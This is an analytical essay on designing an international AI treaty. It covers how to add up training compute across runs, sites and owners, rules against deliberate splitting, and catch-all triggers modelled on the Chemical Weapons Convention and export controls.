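Suppose a developer spends the following amounts on one model. The figures are invented.

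| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^23 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Three post-training runs of 6 × 10^22 each | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| **Total** | **1.13 × 10^24** |

If officials judge each run alone, as in the MIRI draft, the model is legal because pre-training stays under the 10^24 limit and each post-training run stays under 10^23. If they add the runs together, as the EU does, the developer has exceeded the same 10^24 limit by 13%.

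They could also add up the training runs and leave out the synthetic data, which gives 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. California's frontier law counts compute in roughly this way, adding fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. In this example, the model's legality depends on whether the synthetic data is counted.

The MIRI draft would still require American and Chinese inspectors to approve each of the four runs, because all are above 10^22 FLOP, and either could refuse the last. But a developer could not tell in advance when the inspectors would refuse another run in a series, and the two might disagree.

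The same gap appears in existing law at ten times the scale. A company that published only its pre-training figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would seem to fall outside the EU's presumption of systemic risk, even though its full total of 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within it.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data gives a better picture of what a model can do, but it is harder to check, because generating data is inference and an inspector cannot easily tell it from answering customers. The MIRI draft allows officials to examine the training data before a run, so they could compare the number of synthetic tokens with the developer's estimate. At two operations per weight and token, a model with a trillion weights would generate about 75 billion tokens with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Comparing tokens gives only a minimum for the compute used, because officials would not see data that the developer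 generated and threw away.

Chemical regulators faced a similar problem with intermediates, substances that a plant makes and uses up within one process. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, intermediates count if they are stable enough to isolate, even if nobody isolates them. Since companies often don't measure them, the OPCW accepts declarations based on calculation. Intermediates don't count for unlisted organic chemicals. An AI treaty could copy this split by having only developers in the strictest tier include an estimate of the compute used to generate data.

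### Building on another company's model

If all the compute used to train a model also counted toward every modified version, a student who used one accelerator for an hour to adjust a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be the developer of a model above the threshold in the MIRI ban. The withdrawn American export entry for weights used this method. It makes some sense for custody, because the altered copy may be as dangerous as the original, but less sense for duties such as testing and reporting.

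Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out that figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a separate covered model, while anything less would have produced a derivative of the original. The MIRI draft also uses a fixed threshold, but sets it far lower and applies it to each run. For DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the European threshold is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, thirteen times the compute at which the MIRI draft would ban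 the work.

A proportional threshold has the same weakness as the 30% rule for chemical mixtures, because the exempt amount grows with the size of the whole. For a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or three times California's threshold for the largest developers. A company could use nearly that much compute to change the model and still count only as a modifier. Several companies could also change a model in turn, each staying under a third, while the total compute doubled.

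The rule for toxic Schedule 2 mixtures exempts a mixture only if both its concentration and its amount are small. An AI treaty could likewise exempt a modification only if its compute was below both a third of the original's and a fixed figure, such as the 10^23 FLOP in the MIRI draft. It could also keep a running total of post-training for each model, much as the Indian guidance adds up the year's top-ups. Under these two measures, a long series of medium-sized runs would no longer be exempt, but the student's hour still would be.

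### Training across distant sites

The case for adding up compute across sites depends on whether distant machines can train one model together. Slow connections normally make this inefficient, but a few groups have openly used newer methods to train language models over the public internet.

In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained on about a trillion tokens by machines on three continents. Assuming six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2025 the company used contributors around the world for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion weights. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

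These projects were public and their participants wanted them to work, so they are evidence that split training is technically possible, not that it could be kept secret. They are also small by commercial standards. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and no published project has come near that over ordinary internet links. A treaty concerned only with the largest runs could therefore focus on big sites for now, as long as it also counted neighboring data centers joined by fast private links.

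The evidence is more worrying for a treaty with the MIRI limits. A few years ago, this kind of training could not reach the scale of any of the three projects, and Covenant-72B used almost half the compute at which the MIRI ban begins. The draft's memory limit is meant to hinder such training, but it would probably constrain much larger models more than ones of this size, because 72 billion weights take up only 144 GB at 2 bytes each.

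Many independent people and companies contributed machines to these projects, and officials who added up compute by owner or by site might find nothing over a limit. They would see the total only if they added up the work done on one model, wherever it happens and whoever pays for it.

### Rules against deliberate splitting

Any rule for adding up compute leaves gaps, so drafters often add a second kind of rule that forbids arranging activities to stay under a limit. The MIRI draft does this for chips. Under Article V, owners of small, unmonitored groups of chips may not rotate them among sites "to defeat monitoring". Governments may not break up, conceal or reassign chips to evade the duty to put large clusters in declared facilities.

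American banks have long followed such a rule. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and if a bank knows that several transactions in one business day are for the same person, it must add them together, regardless of why they were split. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to split transactions if the purpose is to avoid the report, even when the money was obtained legally.

Rules that depend on motive have been hard to apply. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had split his payments on a casino debt, because prosecutors had not shown that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove intent to avoid the report. The law has also hurt innocent people. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of seizures under it and found that most of the owners had earned the money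 legally.

Proving motive would be harder still under a treaty. A court can question a gambler and read his messages, but a government accused of scattering its chips will say that it moved them for maintenance, and no judge can compel it to open its files. Scher and colleagues partly avoid the problem. Article II of their draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the accuser has to prove only that a state broke the limits.

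That presumption helps after a violation but does not address training split into pieces that each stay below a limit. A treaty could address this with a narrower presumption, for example by treating all training on one model, or on copies of it, within twelve months as a single run unless the developer showed that the projects were separate. Inspectors would have to establish only that the models were related and the training dates close together.

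Another provision in the MIRI draft addresses rotation by requiring governments to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and to wait for approval. An unreported move is a breach whatever the reason for it. The drawback is that a company moving a few servers between offices for an innocent reason also has to wait two weeks.

A treaty probably needs both a rule on total compute and a rule on intent, with the first covering most cases. Companies can calculate a total in advance, and inspectors can check it. The rule on intent would cover rare schemes that the drafters did not foresee, and a government would need strong evidence to invoke it.

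### What adding up costs universities and cloud customers

A training threshold that leaves universities alone when compute is counted per run may catch them when it is counted per owner. Suppose a university has 40 research groups, and each trains a separate small model with 5 × 10^20 FLOP in a year. Each run is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires a report. But under a rule that adds up all of one owner's training, the university has used 2 × 10^22 FLOP and must report, even though none of the models merits a regulator's attention.

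The chemical rules usually total each chemical separately across the plants on a site, so a laboratory complex with small amounts of many listed chemicals may not have to declare any of them. They combine different substances only for unlisted organic chemicals, where the limit is a generous 200 tonnes. For AI, the nearest equivalent of one chemical is one model and its descendants.

Adding up compute by model is harder for cloud companies, because one developer can train a model with several providers, each of which sees only its own share. To produce a total, the providers would have to exchange information about customers, and they might still disagree. Governments have a similar problem when they declare how many tonnes of chemicals they trade. The OPCW describes mismatches between one country's declared exports and another's declared imports as a major, long-standing problem. The causes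 include different cut-offs for mixtures, shipments that cross the end of a year, and confusion over units. Two cloud companies could easily count 8-bit operations differently, or disagree about whether a reserved but idle chip counts.

Under a rule based on intent, providers would have to watch for customers who seem to be dividing their work. Many customers use two providers to save money or in case one fails. A provider that feared punishment for missing a scheme would probably report all such customers, as cautious banks do with unusual deposits, and officials would have more reports than they could read.

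Putting the main duty on the developer would be simpler, because the developer knows which runs belong to which model. Developers would keep a running total of the compute used for each model above some modest size, and providers would only confirm, when officials asked, how many chip-hours they had sold. Before starting a run that would take the total over a limit, a developer would have to declare it. Chemical companies have a similar duty when their plans change during the year, and their governments must tell the OPCW at least five days before the new activity begins. An AI treaty would need longer notice, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

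## Catching capable systems that no list names

Adding up compute helps only when the total passes a limit. A developer might build a dangerous system without reaching one, by copying a larger model's skills, using chips that no list covers, or finding a method that needs very little computing. Ordinary factories that could switch to making weapons pose a similar problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since the general purpose criterion gives inspectors no guidance on where to look, the Convention requires members to declare thousands of plants that make no listed chemical.

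### Chemical plants outside the schedules

The Convention calls these sites other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), and India's National Authority describes them as a fourth category beside the three schedules. A site belongs to this category if, in the previous calendar year, it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant that already handles those elements is a little closer to being able to make a weapon. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

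Governments report very little about each site. Part IX of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires them to give the owner's name, the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and a range for total output, but they don't have to name the products. The output ranges are so wide that a site making 1,100 tonnes a year falls in the same one as a site making 9,900.

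A facility's equipment matters more than its products. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) as facilities that may be capable of making materials related to chemical weapons. A company can change its products from one year to the next while keeping the same reactors, and a register of products would be large, commercially sensitive and soon out of date.

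The Convention's threshold measures last year's output, so an idle plant doesn't have to be declared, even if it has the same reactors as one that does. An AI version should count the chips installed at a site, because their owner can switch them from one job to another within a day.

At the end of 2024, according to OPCW (2025), 80 countries had declarable OCPFs. The table compares these sites with the scheduled ones.

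| Type of site | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 8 |

Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) make up 84% of all declarable industrial sites. Inspectors visited about 3% of the inspectable ones in 2024, and at that rate they would reach the average site once every 32 years. They visited 130 in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

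The treaty also limits yearly inspections of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs in each country. The limit is three plus 5% of the sites the country has declared, up to 20. A country with 100 sites can receive eight visits, and one with 1,000 can receive 20, or 2% of its sites. A site's chance of a visit is therefore lowest in the countries with the most sites. A similar limit in an AI treaty would mostly favor the United States and China.

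Visits last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend them. Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals, and they see company records only if the government agrees. The OPCW recorded no "uncertainties" in any of its 200 industry inspections in 2024, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Three of the OCPFs it visited turned out not to qualify for inspection because of mistakes in their declarations. Nobody can tell from these results whether the visits deter cheating or there was nothing to find.

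### Unlisted goods sold for a known purpose

Export law has a different kind of catch-all, which depends on what the seller knows. Under American rules, a company exporting an item on no control list normally needs no license. It does need one if it knows that the buyer will use the item in a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program or in certain missile programs, or if the Bureau of Industry and Security tells it that a license is required. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so a seller can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

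The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports has a similar rule, but a seller that knows an export is intended for weapons must notify its government, which then decides whether to require a license. This suits a small company that suspects a weapons purpose but has no means of investigating.

American officials have already used this approach for AI hardware. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send many unlisted parts to China if they know the parts are for a supercomputer. The rule defines a supercomputer partly by its speed on 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, and about 3,000 H100s would meet either speed threshold. The government also used its power to inform a seller that it needs a license in its April 2025 letter about NVIDIA's H20, a chip that had stayed below every limit on the list. NVIDIA said officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese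 supercomputer.

In May 2025 the bureau warned exporters that they might need a license to supply chips to a data center if they knew it would train models on behalf of Chinese companies for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is probably the closest current law comes to a catch-all for training runs.

The owner of an OCPF has to declare any site above a certain output, even if nobody suspects anything. An end-use rule can cover something as small as a single machine part, but it applies only once somebody has grounds for suspicion. End-use rules also give sellers a reason not to ask questions, and they don't apply to a company that uses its own equipment in its own country.

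### Three triggers for AI

An AI treaty could combine these ideas with tests of what models can do. It could cover unlisted hardware above a set capacity and models that show certain capabilities in tests, and include a general prohibition based on purpose. No published proposal seems to combine all three this way, and the figures here are illustrative.

The owner of any site with more than 100 H100-equivalents of computing power would declare the site, whatever kind of processor it used. The threshold would fall to 15 H100-equivalents if fast links connected the chips, since those sites are closer to being able to train a large model. This is the same ratio as in the Convention, whose threshold for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine is 15% of its general one. The declaration could be as short as the one for "other chemical production facilities", with the owner, address,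 main use and a range for capacity.

A capacity trigger would add little to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which already requires groups of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be in monitored facilities. The draft requires no declaration below that threshold, so a trigger there would mean registering single servers. The trigger matters more in a treaty with higher limits. If negotiators chose to inspect only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, short declarations would be the main source of information about smaller clusters.

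Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 MW, although many of them have no AI chips. Inspecting 3% of them a year would take about 2,500 to 7,500 inspector-days if each visit took as many as an OCPF inspection does. The OPCW used 2,223 inspector-days for all its industry inspections in 2024. An agency could manage the data center inspections, but visits that short would probably establish only that the chips were there and that the declared use was plausible.

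Developers would report any model that passed an agreed test for dangerous abilities, however little compute it took to train. Most would never run the test, so the treaty could borrow an approach from export law and apply the reporting duty to anyone who knows that a model has passed or has been told so by the treaty body. Officials could test published models and write to the developers of those that passed. A company that had seen strong warning signs in its own tests could not avoid the duty by declining to run the official one.

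**Purpose.** The treaty would forbid members to build a certain kind of system by any method, including methods nobody has thought of yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way. In February 2026, five European governments said their investigations had found that Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. This frog toxin, which laboratories can also make, is more toxic than the nerve agent VX but is on no schedule. The OPCW's Director-General replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory.

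Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues is the closest AI equivalent. It bars members from developing artificial superintelligence, or trying to, "by any means". It also bans activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but only "as described in this Agreement", which seems to refer to the draft's lists of training runs and research. On that reading, someone who made progress with a method the agreement did not describe would break the article only if they were trying to build superintelligence.

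Proving that a developer aims to build superintelligence would be difficult. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks, but the companies would presumably stop saying so once a treaty made it illegal. The draft presumes that unauthorized development aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove the goal when a developer breaks the training limits. The presumption doesn't help against a developer who stays within the limits, because there is no violation from which to infer the goal.

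Checking quantities, as chemical inspectors do, would not help catch an AI project that needs only a few chips, because the project would have no more chips than an innocent use could explain.

### Testing the triggers

The table shows which triggers would cover four hypothetical systems.

| Case | Capacity | Capability | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model distilled from a frontier model | No | Yes, if someone tests it | Probably not |
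| 400 gaming cards in a warehouse | Yes | Only once they have produced a dangerous model | Only with evidence of a banned goal |
| A new method that uses eight accelerators | No | Yes, but late | Yes, if the goal is superintelligence |
| An old model with better agent software | Only if the operator has many chips | Yes, if the test covers the whole system | Probably not |

#### The distilled model

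Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train a model with 7 billion weights on a frontier model's answers. That is half the compute at which the MIRI draft requires a report, and 16 H100s could supply it in less than four days. Training compute is the poorest guide to capability in cases like this, because the compute that produced the skill was used to train the frontier model.

Besides the developer, the company that sold the answers might know. At six operations per weight and token, the run covers about 120 billion tokens. Buying them all at $10 per million would cost $1.2 million, and a customer who buys that much text with no apparent use for it is easy to notice. But the seller would see much less if the developer trained several times on a smaller set of answers, and nothing if the developer generated the answers with an open model on its own machines.

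Once somebody publishes the small model, officials can test it. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. If an automated test took one accelerator-hour for each, 230 accelerators could test them all in a year, which a treaty body could afford. False alarms would be harder to deal with. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, officials would have to send about 20,000 letters to students, hobbyists and small companies. Grouping models with the same parent would greatly reduce that number, since many are slight variations on a few popular ones.

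None of this helps with a small model that its developer keeps private. A private model can still do harm, but fewer people have it.

#### The gaming cards

An RTX 4090 counts as about a third of an H100, so 400 of them come to about 134 H100-equivalents, over the general threshold of 100. They could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three months at best, and slow links between them would make the run take considerably longer.

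Each card can draw 450 watts, so the warehouse's 400 cards could use 180 kilowatts before cooling, and its landlord and electricity supplier would notice the demand. The wholesaler would remember an order that large. None of them would know what the owner was computing, but the capacity trigger doesn't require them to.

The trigger would also cover animation studios, cloud-gaming services, cryptocurrency miners and some universities. A gaming café with 100 of the cards would have about 33 H100-equivalents on an ordinary network and nothing to declare. Businesses above the threshold would file a one-page form each year and face a small chance of a visit, which seems tolerable. The burden would be much less tolerable if the same threshold triggered the MIRI draft's duty to move the chips to a shared facility.

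If the duty to declare depends on how many AI accelerator cards are at each site, an owner of 400 could avoid it by putting 100 at each of four addresses. A rule that counts all the computing done on one model would still apply, but officials would first have to discover that the sites were connected.

#### The new method

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not be robust if a small team discovered a way of building AI that needs only one standard server of eight accelerators. They expect that governments might eventually extend the research restrictions beyond today's neural networks to other kinds of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

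The capacity trigger can't practically cover this case. A threshold low enough to include eight chips would apply to every laboratory, hospital and company that owned a single AI server, and inspectors would learn only that the server existed. The capability trigger applies in principle, but someone has to build a working system before it can pass a test. Because the method is so cheap, the team could have a much stronger system a few weeks later.

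A duty to report surprising efficiency would give more warning. For example, the treaty could require developers to tell its governing body about any system, dangerous or not, that matched a named reference model with less than one hundredth of that model's training compute. Very few harmless projects would qualify, since a hundredfold saving is far outside the normal yearly gain. The exception is distillation, which can look extremely efficient if officials ignore the compute used to train the parent model, so the rule would have to include that compute.

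Even so, only the team and perhaps a few colleagues would know about the result, and they might expect to make a fortune from it or fear that officials would pass it to a rival government. Under the purpose trigger, a worried colleague would have a clear violation to report if the team were openly trying to build superintelligence. The violation would be less clear if the team saw its work as basic research, which is probably how such a discovery would begin.

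#### The old model

Agent software is the program around a model that lets it use tools, divide up a task, check its own work and run in many copies. Better software can make a model more capable without changing its weights, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. A model that fell just below the threshold when officials tested it two years ago might exceed it with this year's software.

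If new software makes an existing model more capable, a compute threshold would not detect the change, because nobody trained anything. A capability trigger would work only if the treaty applied it to the whole system, including the software, and officials repeated the tests. The software's developer and the company running it would be the first to know about the improvement, and they may not be the company that trained the model. If the software is open source, thousands of people could discover the improvement at about the same time.

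A rule requiring a new test whenever someone connected a model to new software would cover much of the software industry. It would be cheaper for the treaty body to do the testing. Every three months, officials could test the 20 most capable models below the threshold with the best publicly available agent software, for a total of 80 rounds of tests a year. Developers and operators would have duties only if a combination of model and software passed. This check would miss private software unless its owner reported a result, so large operators might need a separate duty to test their own systems.

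Listing the old model after it passed would also come late if people had already downloaded its weights. The warning would mainly be useful for anticipating the next model and deciding which defenses to prepare.

### Whether a general ban is more than a promise

A skeptic would say that a government planning to cheat will sign a general ban without inspection as readily as an honest one. The history of chemical weapons gives this objection a lot of support, since the general purpose criterion did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the Convention.

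Inspections did not settle the doubts about Syria's declarations either. The OPCW says it has raised 26 issues with them since 2014, and only seven had been resolved by March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the weapons program. OPCW staff visited 20 of them in the year after March 2025, which was possible because Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen in December 2024. Inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one Syrian research center in 2018 and still could not resolve the issue six years later.

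The OPCW also depends on its members to act. The Director-General told the Executive Council that his staff had no authority to investigate allegations about the civil war in Sudan on their own initiative. According to the OPCW, blocking a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council, but as of October 2025 no member had ever requested one.

AI would be harder to investigate than chemical weapons. Chemical agents can leave traces in soil and equipment for years, but a cluster's operator can delete the model and logs in minutes, and the remaining chips have legitimate uses.

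Defenders of a general ban can reply that it matters most after someone discovers a suspected breach. In the epibatidine case, five governments could allege a breach at once, without persuading other members to amend a schedule or arguing about whether the toxin resembled a listed one. The ban also gives governments a basis for domestic laws that can punish a company, protect an employee who reports it and require suppliers to report concerns. Those laws would be effective in countries with independent courts, where many leading AI companies are based.

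Declarations strengthen this reply. If a treaty requires every site with more than 100 H100-equivalents to be registered, an undeclared warehouse of chips is a violation, and the accuser doesn't have to prove what the owner was computing or why. A government could still claim that a company forgot to file, and many companies probably would forget in the first years. That excuse would be less believable for 5,000 chips at a military base.

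The objection is right about a purpose rule on its own, but it is much weaker against a rule combined with a register and some random visits. A secret project with eight accelerators would still be unregistered and would almost certainly not be visited. If a government runs or protects the project, other countries would have to rely on their intelligence services or on an insider willing to talk.
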